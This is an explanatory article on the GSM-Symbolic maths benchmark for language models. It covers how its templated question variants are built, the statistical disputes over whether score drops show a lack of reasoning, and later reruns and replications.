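# GSM-Symbolic and the debate over whether language models reason

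## What GSM-Symbolic is and how its questions are made

GSM-Symbolic is a test of how well large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, solve grade-school maths problems when the details of the problems change. Six researchers, five at Apple and one from Washington State University who was an intern at Apple, published it in October 2024. They took 100 questions from an older, popular test called GSM8K, replaced the names and numbers with blanks, and refilled the blanks many times to make thousands of new questions that require the same calculations. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new questions than on the originals, and all of them scored lower still when the questions contained an irrelevant remark.

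Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) proposed in *GSM-Symbolic* that the models reproduce solution steps from their training data instead of really reasoning through such problems. Other researchers have since disputed whether the drops are larger than chance would produce, and whether drops of any size could support a conclusion about reasoning. Both disputes depend on details of how the test works.

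### GSM8K and the trouble with a fixed test

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). The name stands for "grade school math" and the size of the collection, which is about 8,500 word problems. Each problem takes between two and eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. For example, one asks how much food a kennel needs in a week for three German Shepherds that each eat 5 kilograms a day and two bulldogs that each eat 3 kilograms a day. The dogs eat 21 kilograms a day, so the answer is 147 kilograms. The researchers judged that a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem. Paid contractors wrote the problems and then re-solved one another's. After repairs, they still disagreed on 1.7% of a sample, which is roughly the share of questions that are broken or ambiguous. The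 collection has 7,473 problems for training models and 1,319 for testing them.

OpenAI published all of this, including the answers, and developers train language models on enormous amounts of public text. If that text contains the test questions, a model can give a right answer that it has in effect already seen. This is called contamination, and it is hard to rule out from outside because many developers disclose little about their training data. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026), a re-analysis of the Apple results, describes concern about contamination as the motive for building GSM-Symbolic.

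Mirzadeh and colleagues use a GSM8K question about a woman called Sophie as their illustration. Sophie gets out toys for her nephew: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. She has also bought a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. How many balls were in the tube? The first three groups make 48, and 62 − 48 = 14. A model that had stored "14" along with the text of this question would give the same answer as one that added up the toys and subtracted. If the total were changed from 62 to 70, only the second model would get the correct answer, 22.

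Besides contamination, a fixed test like GSM8K has the weakness that it gives a model a single score, say 87%, on a single list of questions. Nobody can tell from that score how much it would change on another list of equally hard questions, or whether the model does worse when problems are long, use large numbers or include distracting details. Several groups had already tried rewritten tests by the time GSM-Symbolic appeared. GSM1K was a new, private set of questions in the style of GSM8K, GSM-Plus was a fixed set of altered GSM8K questions, and functional MATH applied a similar idea to a different and harder dataset.

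### From one question to a template

Cobbe and colleagues tried to keep templates out of GSM8K because a test question that differs only superficially from a training question is a poor test. They told their writers not to reuse a problem's setting and used similarity scores to catch those who did. GSM-Symbolic, by contrast, uses templates so that researchers can keep the method of solution fixed and vary everything else.

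To make one, the researchers went through the Sophie question and marked whatever could change without changing the method. "Sophie" became a slot called *name*. "Nephew" became a slot called *family*, with three permitted fillings. The counts of blocks, animals and rings became *x*, *y* and *z*, and there are two more slots for the total and for the answer. Every numerical slot has a permitted range. One condition ties the numbers together:

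x + y + z + ans = total

Without that condition, a random draw could leave Sophie with fewer toys than she had before she bought the balls. The researchers put the same slots into the worked solution, so each new question has its own correct answer.

| Slot | Stands for | Original question | Permitted values | An invented variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| name | the adult | Sophie | a list of names | Priya |
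| family | the child | nephew | nephew, cousin, brother | cousin |
| x | building blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 | 47 |
| y | stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 | 23 |
| z | stacking rings | 9 | 5 to 100 | 36 |
| total | all the toys | 62 | 100 to 500 | 231 |
| ans | bouncy balls | 14 | 85 to 200 | 125 |

The last column, made up for illustration, gives this shortened question: Priya gets out 47 blocks, 23 stuffed animals and 36 rings for her cousin, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 231 toys. How many balls were in the tube? The first three groups total 106 toys, so the tube held 231 − 106 = 125 balls.

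The template's permitted values exclude Sophie's original numbers. Her total of 62 is below the minimum of 100, and her 14 balls are below the minimum of 85. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov point this out in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they kept the ranges close to GSM8K's and widened them slightly, because many random draws fail the conditions and they needed enough that pass, but the change for this template is more than slight. This matters because larger numbers make arithmetic mistakes more likely, and the researchers were not trying to measure those.

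Other templates carry other conditions. A common one is divisibility, so that nobody ends up with 4.6 children or a third of a bus.

The researchers then used a program to confirm that none of the original values remained in the template's text, that those values satisfied the template's conditions, and that they produced the original answer. (Sophie's numbers satisfy the sum condition, whatever the ranges allow.) People also read ten random variants from every template. After testing all the models, the researchers reviewed by hand any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly, because a question almost no model can solve may have a faulty answer key. These checks are good at catching broken questions, but they aren't designed to establish that a variant is exactly as hard as its original, which is also necessary for a fair comparison of scores.

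### The versions and the models

For the full test, the researchers picked 100 questions at random from GSM8K's test set, made a template from each, and generated 50 variants per template. They arranged the resulting 5,000 questions into 50 sets of 100, each with one variant of every template. A model therefore gets 50 scores instead of the one it would get from GSM8K, so the researchers can see how much the scores vary as well as their average.

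They also produced several versions of the test, each altering something different. The additions to Priya's question below are invented.

- In the names-only version, people, places, foods and currencies change while the numbers stay put. The arithmetic is identical, so a lower score would suggest that the model depends on the original wording.
- In the numbers-only version the names stay and the values change. This probes whether a model's success was tied to particular values, though it can also make the arithmetic harder.
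- The main GSM-Symbolic set changes names and numbers together.
- GSM-M1 has one clause fewer than the main set. Priya might have no stacking rings.
- GSM-P1 has one more clause, and GSM-P2 two more, all of which affect the calculation. If Priya's 231 toys also included 12 toy cars, the answer would fall to 113. With GSM-M1 at the easy end, these versions are meant to isolate the effect of difficulty, although an extra clause does not always add exactly one step.
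- GSM-NoOp ("no operation") adds a clause that sounds relevant and should change nothing, such as a remark that nine of the rings are a bit smaller than the rest, or, in the paper's best-known case, that some kiwis are. Priya's tube still held 125 balls. The researchers wanted to know whether models can tell which information matters.

Twenty-one of the 25 models were open, meaning anyone can download and run them. They came from Google (the Gemma family), Microsoft (Phi), Mistral and Meta (Llama 3), and had between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Some appear twice, once in raw form and once after further training to follow instructions. The other four were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, which outsiders could use only through the company's service. The two o1 models were new at the time, and OpenAI had trained them to work through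 problems at length before answering. Every model dates from October 2024 or earlier, so the open ones in particular are small and old by present standards.

### How a model takes the test

A language model answers by continuing a text called the prompt. In these experiments, the prompt began with an instruction to solve maths questions step by step, as an expert would, followed by eight solved problems and then the new question. Researchers call this "8-shot" prompting because each solved example is a "shot". The examples were the standard eight for GSM8K.

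The examples include worked steps, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using eight handwritten examples. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of three. An ordinary prompt would give only the answer, 11. Wei, Wang and colleagues first showed that two cans of three make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. When a large model is given examples like this, it writes out steps for the new question too and gets many more questions right. In the case that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 16% to 47%. The method has since become routine, so Mirzadeh and colleagues were testing the models under favourable and fairly ordinary conditions. In their early trials, the number of examples made little difference.

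The other technical choice was greedy decoding. A model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software can choose the next token at random according to those probabilities, or it can always take the most likely one, as greedy decoding does. So if a model solves Sophie's problem and fails Priya's under greedy decoding, the difference comes from how it handles the two texts rather than from chance. The two o1 models were an exception because OpenAI's service gave no control over decoding, so the same prompt could produce different answers.

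Greedy decoding shows only one of the many answers a model could have written. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024) reports an experiment in which Google's PaLM 2 was given no worked examples. Its greedy answer was often just a number, with no working. When the researchers forced a different first token and let the model continue greedily, it frequently wrote step-by-step solutions. So a wrong greedy answer is weak evidence that a model can't reach the right one, though the worked examples in the GSM-Symbolic prompt should narrow the gap between the greedy answer and what the model can do.

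A program scores only the final number, not the steps leading to it. It searches for the phrase that announces the final answer and, if it finds none, takes the last number in the response. This is cruder than marking the steps, as a teacher would, but perhaps not by much. Wei and colleagues read 50 GSM8K solutions in which an older Google model had reached the right answer, and found the steps sound in all but two, where the model was right by coincidence.

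### What the authors mean by reasoning

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as a process in which an agent, human or machine, "employs logical steps to achieve a 'novel' goal". Novelty is the most important part of this definition because it distinguishes reasoning from recalling a solution or imitating familiar steps. They add that an agent usually needs to break a new problem into smaller ones and combine known steps to solve it. By this standard the Priya question is a mild test, since its numbers are new but it takes exactly the same steps as the Sophie question.

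GSM-Symbolic hypothesises that scores fall because current models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". The paper grants that this goes beyond memorising words, and that models can match fairly abstract patterns of steps. This is a different charge from contamination, because a model that had never seen a GSM8K test question could still be solving Priya's problem by its likeness to thousands of other subtraction problems, without applying any general rule.

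The paper presents this as a hypothesis, and says only that pattern matching is "likely" to be the reason for the errors on GSM-NoOp. However, it uses terms more loosely than its definition would suggest, alternating between "logical", "formal", "true" and "genuine" reasoning, which are not obviously the same thing. For example, a pupil who solves the problem about Sophie's toys by counting on her fingers is reasoning, but few people would call her reasoning formal.

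*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) first appeared as a preprint on 7 October 2024 and drew a large audience online. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, published it in 2025. A later revision adds a reply to critics of its statistics, chiefly Ivanova and colleagues. In the reply, the researchers stand by their view of reasoning but accept that they should have stated their assumptions more clearly.

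## Do scores fall when only names and numbers change?

Most of the models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested scored lower when only names and numbers changed, usually by a few percentage points. Gemma2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, answered 87.0% of the original 100 questions correctly and averaged 79.1% on the variants. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini went from 88.0% to 82.1%. GPT-4o's score barely changed (95.0% to 94.9%), and o1-mini did slightly better on the variants. The paper reports that the original score was on the high side of the variant scores for 21 of the 25 models. According to the abstract, "the performance of all models declines" when only the numbers change, but one of the paper's captions says "most models", which fits the results better.

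Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. When only the names changed, a model's original score was fairly close to the middle of its 50 new scores. Changing only the numbers lowered the average and spread the scores out more, and when both changed, the average fell further and the spread widened again.

The drop in the average and the spread between sets are separate findings, and either could occur without the other. A model could average 87% on the variants while its scores on individual sets range from 80% to 94%, or it could score exactly 79% on every set.

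### How much scores should vary

Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini scored about 15 points higher. Mirzadeh and colleagues find it striking that scores vary at all, since every set requires the same reasoning steps.

Some variation is to be expected from any model that makes occasional mistakes. Suppose Gemma2-9B had a 79.1% chance of solving each question, independently of the others. Its scores on sets of 100 would then have a standard deviation of

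√(0.791 × 0.209 / 100) ≈ 0.041, or 4.1 points

With 50 sets, the best and worst scores typically lie about four and a half standard deviations apart, so the simple model predicts a gap of about 18 points here. The actual standard deviation was 2.99 points, so Gemma2-9B's scores varied less than predicted. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made a similar comparison for other language models in their ICLR Blogposts article. They also found less variation than the simple model predicts, and concluded that the spread is unsurprising.

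The simple model predicts too much variation because it treats every question as equally hard. Each set contains one variant of every template, and some templates are much easier than others. If p is a language model's success rate on a template, that template adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of correct answers. A template the language model always or never solves adds nothing. For example, a language model that always solved 64 templates and got the other 36 right 42% of the time would also average 79.1%, but with a standard deviation of about 3.0 points.

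Długosz and colleagues found direct evidence of this unevenness between templates when they reran the test. On 42 of the 100 templates, the instruction-trained version of Gemma2-9B either got the original and all 50 variants right or got all 51 wrong.

If a model got either every version of a template right or every version wrong, the spread would be zero. Mirzadeh and colleagues expect this consistency from an ideal reasoner, which is why they attach so much weight to any spread. The results show that Gemma2-9B isn't perfectly consistent. But we would expect such results from a model that usually applies the right method and sometimes makes a mistake, as well as from one that matches patterns.

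### Testing the drop in one model

Gemma2-9B's drop was 7.9 points. To check whether chance could produce it, Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test, which compares the average of the 50 variant scores with a fixed value, here 87.0. The uncertainty in that average is 2.99/√50, or about 0.42 points, so

t = 7.9 / 0.42 ≈ 18.7

A value this large practically rules out chance. The paper reports significant results for the vast majority of models, but not for Llama3-8B or GPT-4o.

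This test treats 87.0 as exact, but that score comes from only 100 questions and could easily have been a few points higher or lower. Generating more variants would make t arbitrarily large (about 187 with 5,000 sets instead of 50) without providing any more information about the original score.

A two-proportion test, which allows for uncertainty in both scores, compares 87 correct out of 100 with 3,955 out of 5,000. The standard error of the difference is 4.1 points, nearly all of it from the smaller group, so z = 7.9/4.1 ≈ 1.93. If the model were equally good at both kinds of question, a gap at least this large would occur about 5.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.054), just above the usual 5% threshold.

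This test is arguably too strict, because it ignores that the originals and the variants share templates. An unusually easy selection of templates would raise both scores, so it can't explain a gap between them. *GSM-Symbolic* suggests a better comparison in a figure caption, which describes the original questions as basically one more draw from the templates. If they were, Gemma2-9B's score of 87.0 on them would be about 2.6 standard deviations above its average on such draws (p ≈ 0.009). That is fairly strong evidence of a real drop in this model, but the paper singled out Gemma2-9B for its relatively large drop, and at least one original question, Sophie's, falls outside its own template's ranges.

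### Testing all the models

Ivanova and colleagues didn't have the models' answers to individual questions, so they couldn't match originals with variants. For each of the 25 models, they used Fisher's exact test, which is similar to the two-proportion test. Three models did significantly worse on the variants (Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2), one did significantly better (Llama3-8B), and the other 21 showed no significant difference.

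Ivanova and colleagues also looked for a general trend. They took one model from each of seven families, because related models tend to behave alike, and used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the score differences by size and checks whether the drops outweigh the gains. The result was p = 0.047 with the largest model in each family and p = 0.078 with the smallest. They call this weak evidence of a decline, which seems right.

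However, two of their four significant results probably come from mistakes in the table they were working from. Seven models appear in it both in raw ("base") form and in an instruction-trained ("instruct") version. In five of these pairs, both versions have exactly the same average on the variants and the same standard deviation to two decimal places. It is very unlikely that different models would agree so closely five times over. The rerun by Długosz and colleagues gives them different scores:

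| Model | Published average on variants, both versions | Rerun, base | Rerun, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 8.2 | 12.0 | 7.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 25.6 | 47.7 | 22.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | 40.1 | 20.9 | 41.8 |
| Gemma2-9B | 79.1 | 61.1 | 82.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 74.6 | 47.4 | 69.9 |

The published figure is closer to the instruct version's every time. It looks as though someone entered the instruct models' scores in the base models' rows. Długosz and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the published ones mainly because developers updated the model files, but that wouldn't explain identical rows. In the rerun, the base Gemma-7B falls by 0.3 points instead of 24.4, and the base Llama3-8B falls by 7.6 points instead of gaining 13.6. That leaves Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2 from the original four.

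In their reply to the critics, Mirzadeh and colleagues object to treating a model's answers as coin flips weighted by its average score. A pupil who can do all grade-school problems and no high-school ones will score 10 every time on a test with ten of each. Under the coin-flip assumption, her score would vary.

They would prefer to compare a model's result on each variant with its result on the original question, using variants that change only the names so that harder arithmetic can't explain any difference. A model that truly reasons should solve every renamed copy if it solved the original and none if it didn't, but Gemma2-9B did neither reliably.

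The reply is right that originals should be compared with their variants, but this comparison measures consistency and can't establish a drop in scores. Suppose a model solves some template half the time, whatever names are in it. It will often solve the original and fail a renamed copy, which breaks the authors' rule, but its average on the copies will be no lower than on the originals. The authors concede that under the critics' assumptions their results on the drop "would likewise be statistically non-significant", and they leave readers to choose between the two sets of assumptions.

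### Twenty models rerun

Długosz and colleagues ran 20 of the 21 open models again and kept every answer, so they could match each original with its own variants. The latest version of their paper uses a mixed model, a kind of regression suited to data that come in groups:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × variant + u

Here *variant* is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, and u is a separate adjustment for each template (a "random intercept"), which lets hard templates start lower than easy ones. The value of b measures the drop from original to variant within the same template.

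Matching questions by template can change whether a difference in scores is statistically significant. The base version of Gemma2-9B scored 69.0% on the originals and 61.1% on the variants. A two-proportion test on those figures gives p ≈ 0.11, while the mixed model, which matches by template, gives p = 0.024. Much of the uncertainty in a score from 100 questions comes from which questions were chosen. The originals and variants share the same templates, so matching them cancels out that part of the uncertainty.

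The instruct version, which is the more likely source of the published scores of 87.0% and 79.1%, fell from 86.0% to 82.6%. That drop is less than half the published one and is not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop. Running 20 tests at the 5% level should produce one false alarm on average, so the researchers also applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. After the correction, only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

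The results for the other 19 models do not rule out a drop, because a hundred original questions are too few to detect a fall of four or five points reliably. Across all 20 models, 19 scored lower on the variants, and the average fall was 5.3 points. Chance alone is a poor explanation for that. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, so anything that made those questions easier than their variants would have contributed to a drop in every model.

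### Are the new numbers harder?

Scores could fall because the new numbers are larger. Mirzadeh and colleagues judged that the range of numbers "does not increase significantly", although the variants have more three-digit answers and fewer shorter ones. They also gave Gemma2-9B and Phi-3-medium thousands of bare arithmetic questions, such as "What is x plus y?", and both models were nearly perfect at addition and subtraction up to four digits.

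A more realistic check looked at the equations that Gemma2-9B's instruct version wrote while solving problems. The model got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. The difference is small, but errors accumulate over a solution. If a problem takes four equations and any mistake ruins the answer, 95.7% of GSM8K solutions and 93.4% of variant solutions would be free of arithmetic errors, a gap of 2.3 points. Arithmetic could therefore account for part of the published 7.9-point drop, though probably not most of it.

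The change in number ranges may lower weaker models' scores more. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often Phi-3.5-mini added numbers of various lengths correctly, and used the results to estimate how often it would get all three calculations in Sophie's problem right. The estimate is 86.6% with number ranges that fit the original question and 82.1% with the ranges in the GSM-Symbolic template. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8B-instruct, the same calculation gives a difference of only 0.8 points.

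The Phi estimate covers a single template and may well be too high. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88.0% on the original 100 questions, some of which take more than three steps, so it is very unlikely to fail 13% of simple three-step sums when it works through a problem.

Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers written as numerals in the questions across the entire collection. The numbers in the variants are clearly larger than those in the originals. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the widest gap between two cumulative distributions, was 0.12 (p < 0.001). This means that the share of numbers at or below a certain size is 12 percentage points higher in the originals.

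To find out whether this matters, the researchers calculated each question's number load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. Sophie's question, with 31, 8, 9 and 62, has a load of 5.1, and Priya's, with 47, 23, 36 and 231, has a load of 7.0. When they added this measure to the mixed model, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight affected language models, including Phi-3.5-mini. It remained significant in Phi-2, Mathstral-7B and the base versions of Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B.

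They then tested these eight models with four other prompts. One reworded the solved examples, and another arranged them under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The last two, one plain and one structured, had the model write a short Python program, which a computer ran so the model didn't have to do the arithmetic.

The models responded quite differently:

- Phi-2 had a significant drop with all three text prompts and none with either code prompt. This suggests that it can set up the problems but struggles with the arithmetic.
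- Gemma-2B still had a drop with the reworded examples but not with the headings. The researchers suspect that it has trouble keeping track of which number belongs to which object.
- The base Llama3-8B coped badly with new text formats altogether. Its score on the originals fell from 55% to 21% with the reworded examples and 16% with the headings, and many of its answers were blank.
- The base Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B had a significant drop only with the original prompt, and larger numbers didn't explain it. For these two, Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except that the models were reproducing patterns from training, much as Mirzadeh and colleagues had proposed.

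The researchers present these profiles as hypotheses, and some are weakly supported. Gemma2-9B's drop went from 7.9 points with the original prompt to 5.5 with the reworded one. The drop was no longer statistically significant, but such a modest change is weak evidence that the wording was responsible. The evidence for Phi-2 is much stronger, because its 20-point drop almost disappeared when a computer did the calculations.

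### Later tests built on the templates

All the models discussed so far date from 2024 or earlier. Researchers have since used the templates mostly to answer other questions.

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched for the variants that are hardest for a given model. Their program changes one name or number at a time and keeps the versions that move the model's working furthest from its usual correct solutions. Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy was 2.2% lower on random variants than on the original problems, and 9.0% lower on the variants the program found. The accuracy of the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B fell by 9.7% and 17.6%, while that of Llama-3.1-70B fell by only 2.3% even on the hard variants.

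A program that searches for failures will find more of them, so the larger figures don't measure how a model does on ordinary questions. But they show that a model can often fail on particular combinations of names and numbers even when its average score drops only slightly. Mondorf and colleagues read a sample of the answers and found that models mostly made small arithmetic errors on the moderately hard variants and often gave badly wrong solutions on the hardest ones. The models in this study also date from 2024.

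Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, including open models as recent as Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. They repaired the English templates, using automatic checks that the default values reproduce the original question, then translated them into 14 other languages. They call the difference between a model's score on the originals and on the variants the "synthetic gap", and illustrate it with Qwen2.5-7B, another 2024 model. They mainly analyze differences between languages.

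Neither study measures the drop in a leading commercial model, but Enevoldsen and colleagues used one to look for faulty questions. They gave 20 variants of every template to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and reviewed by hand each template on which it made a mistake. One question asked how much more likely a die is to show a number above 3 than to show two even numbers in a row. The chances are 50% and 25%, and the question didn't specify whether the answer should be the difference in percentage points or a relative figure, so they reworded it.

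## What added clauses do to scores

Adding a clause to a problem can lower scores far more than changing its names and numbers. This can happen whether the clause changes the calculation, as in GSM-P1 and GSM-P2, or is irrelevant to the answer, as in GSM-NoOp.

### Clauses that change the calculation

One template asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call:

- In GSM-M1, every minute costs $0.60, so the call costs $36.
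- In the main set, the price drops to $0.50 after 10 minutes, which makes $31.
- In GSM-P1, it drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which makes $24.
- In GSM-P2, bills over $10 also get a 25% discount, which makes $18.

Here are four models' average scores, with the standard deviation across sets in brackets:

| Model | GSM-M1 | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-P1 | GSM-P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 55.4 (3.2) | 41.1 (3.4) | 17.4 (4.8) | 5.5 (2.6) |
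| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.6 (2.0) | 82.1 (3.4) | 64.8 (5.4) | 44.8 (6.3) |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 (1.6) | 94.9 (1.9) | 93.9 (2.6) | 88.0 (3.4) |
| o1-preview | 93.6 (1.7) | 92.7 (1.8) | 95.4 (1.7) | 94.0 (2.4) |

Phi-3.5-mini scores 37 points lower on GSM-P2 than on the main set, while o1-preview scores no lower and gets its highest score on GSM-P1. The decline is very consistent across the small open models but does not extend to o1-preview. *GSM-Symbolic* notes this exception in its appendix, although its main text describes the decline as very consistent across all models.

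Mirzadeh and colleagues also point out that the decline speeds up. Phi-3.5-mini loses 5.5 points with the first extra clause, 17.3 with the second and 20.0 with the third. They reason that the number of steps grows evenly while scores fall at an increasing rate, which fits their view that the models aren't reasoning formally. But the number of clauses is a poor measure of difficulty. The phone question takes one arithmetic operation in GSM-M1, four in the main set, seven in GSM-P1 and nine in GSM-P2, and the last clause also adds a condition to check.

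Questions that take more operations give a model more chances to make arithmetic errors. Gemma2-9B's instruct version got 98.3% of its equations right on the main set, 97.4% on GSM-P1 and 97.1% on GSM-P2. If every question took as many operations as the phone question, arithmetic errors alone would lower its score from 79.1% to about 70% on GSM-P1 and 65% on GSM-P2. Its actual scores were 68.1% and 41.8%. This rough estimate from a single template suggests that arithmetic errors could explain much of the drop on GSM-P1 but well under half of the drop on GSM-P2, where the model must often have set up the problem wrongly.

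How much an added clause lowers a score also depends on whether the model can write out its working. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, tested Llama-3.3-70B, which is larger than any open model in the original study. It scored 95.0% on the main set and 91.2% on GSM-P1 when it worked step by step, but 24.1% and 6.8% when told to answer without any working.

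Mirzadeh and colleagues put solved GSM-P1 questions in the prompt and saw no improvement on GSM-P2. They then trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions made from 50 GSM-P1 templates, which slightly raised its score on GSM-P1 and lowered it on GSM-P2. They take this as a sign that more training data won't improve reasoning. One small model trained on variants of 50 questions is weak evidence for such a broad claim. They also suggest that better training may be why the o1 models did so well.

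### Why scores spread out on harder questions

For most models, scores vary more from set to set as clauses are added. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest this is because finding a matching pattern gets harder. Ivanova and colleagues reply in an ICLR Blogposts article that scores on right-or-wrong questions vary most at 50% accuracy, so a model that falls from 82% towards 50% should vary more whatever the cause.

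Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a useful test because its accuracy starts below 50%. Its spread falls from 4.8 points on GSM-P1 to 2.6 on GSM-P2, as the reply predicts for a model that gets almost everything wrong. If spread measured how hard the matching was, it should be widest on GSM-P2. However, the reply can't explain why the spread grew between the main set and GSM-P1, when accuracy was already moving away from 50%.

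Phi-3.5-mini's spread on GSM-P2 is 6.3 points, but with 100 independent questions per set and an average of 44.8%, it should be no more than about 5.0. With 50 questions per set, it could reach 7.0. Smaller sets would explain this excess, which also appears in the GSM-P1 scores. The released GSM-P1 has 5,000 questions, and Qu and Gomes used 87 of its templates in one experiment, so it probably has 100 templates with 50 variants each, like the main set. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the 50 templates for their training experiment separate from the ones they tested on, which would probably leave 50 for testing. Set size and average accuracy together explain the growing spread well enough that it is not evidence of pattern matching.

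### Clauses that should change nothing

Researchers knew before GSM-NoOp that irrelevant details could mislead language models. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a test called GSM-IC from 100 fairly easy GSM8K problems, making many versions of each by inserting one irrelevant sentence. For example, they might add the age of one girl's father to a problem about two girls' ages.

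OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored 95.0% on the original problems and 72.4% with the extra sentences. Only 6 of the 100 problems survived every distraction that the researchers tried. Several remedies helped:

- An instruction to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised the score to 77.8%.
- A worked example that itself contained an irrelevant sentence raised it to 76.8%.
- Sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer raised it to 88.1%.

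The size of the irrelevant number made little difference, but sentences that shared words with the problem were more distracting. GSM-NoOp exploits this weakness because its clauses usually concern the things the question asks about.

GPT-4o fell from 94.9% on the main set to 63.1% on GSM-NoOp, and o1-preview fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. Phi-3-mini fell from about 84% on GSM8K to 18.0% on GSM-NoOp. The paper's abstract gives this drop as "up to 65%", but the figure is in percentage points, and the model lost nearly four-fifths of its correct answers.

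The statistical dispute does not extend to GSM-NoOp. Ivanova and colleagues found few significant drops when only names and numbers changed, but they report in the ICLR Blogposts article that all 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp than on the original 100 questions.

### Changing the worked examples

To help the models, Mirzadeh and colleagues in one experiment replaced the eight standard worked examples in the prompt with eight solved variants of the target question that left out the irrelevant clause. A model could then reach the right answer by copying the steps and putting in the new numbers. Llama3-8B and Phi-3 hardly improved, but some models that were weaker on the ordinary questions improved a lot. The researchers found this notable but did not explain it.

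In the other experiment, the eight examples came from different GSM-NoOp questions, and their solutions did not use the irrelevant clauses. Llama3-8B's score stayed the same and Phi-3's fell slightly.

The researchers conclude that the problem runs too deep for examples to fix. The first experiment only weakly supports this. They say it makes clear that the extra information is irrelevant, but none of the eight examples contains that information. A reader who saw eight nearly identical questions and then a ninth with a new clause might reasonably think the clause was the point of the ninth. The result also poses a problem for the pattern-matching hypothesis because, as the ICLR Blogposts article notes, it suggests that these models struggle to match patterns even when the pattern is in the prompt.

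The second experiment is better evidence because its examples show how to handle an irrelevant clause. Its result differs from that of Shi and colleagues, whose model improved after seeing such an example. The two studies used different models and distractions, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

### Are the clauses really irrelevant?

People usually mention things because they matter, and in school maths problems nearly every number is there to be used. So a model might include a clause in its calculation because it has guessed, sensibly, that the writer meant it to count. How plausible this is depends on the question. Mirzadeh and colleagues print three examples in full:

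| Question | Added clause | Intended answer | Models' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many kiwis does Oliver have after picking 44, 58 and 88? | Five of the last batch "were a bit smaller than average" | 190 | 185 |
| How much should Liam pay now for his school supplies? | Prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation | $291 | $261.90 |
| How much more do ten $9 loaves cost than ten $3 muffins? | "We" plan to donate three loaves and two muffins | $60 | $39 |

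The correct answer is 190, because the small kiwis still count toward the total and nothing in the question indicates that Oliver threw them away. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the small ones.

The clearest mistake is o1-preview's answer to the inflation question, $261.90. That is what the supplies would have cost last year, but the question is what Liam should pay now. The wording does encourage readers to use the added clause, because it says "assuming that" prices were lower last year. But even a reader who wrongly took the listed prices to be last year's would have to raise them, to about $323, so no sensible reading gives $261.90.

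The question of how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of them is much less clear. An "if" at the end of a question normally introduces a condition that affects the answer. Giving bread away doesn't change what it cost, so $60 is the better answer, but a careful reader could think the writer wanted to count only the food that was kept. The difference is then $39, which is the answer both o1 models gave.

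Of the three published examples, one is a clear error, one is probably an error, and one is a reasonable misunderstanding. Three examples are too few to show how common each kind is in the full set.

### Screening out the ambiguous clauses

A replication in March 2026 tried to measure how much ambiguity matters. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the replicators had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write a distracting clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, with the three published examples as a guide. This produced 945 usable questions. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judge whether each clause was irrelevant, and it accepted only 117.

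They tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On the unscreened questions, the drop was almost the same as in the original study, where GPT-4o lost about 32 points. On the screened questions, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Some of the clauses were clearly right to reject. One changed a basketball player's total by saying that three of his baskets had turned out to be worth two points instead of three. If many of Apple's clauses were like this, GSM-NoOp would greatly overstate how easily models are distracted.

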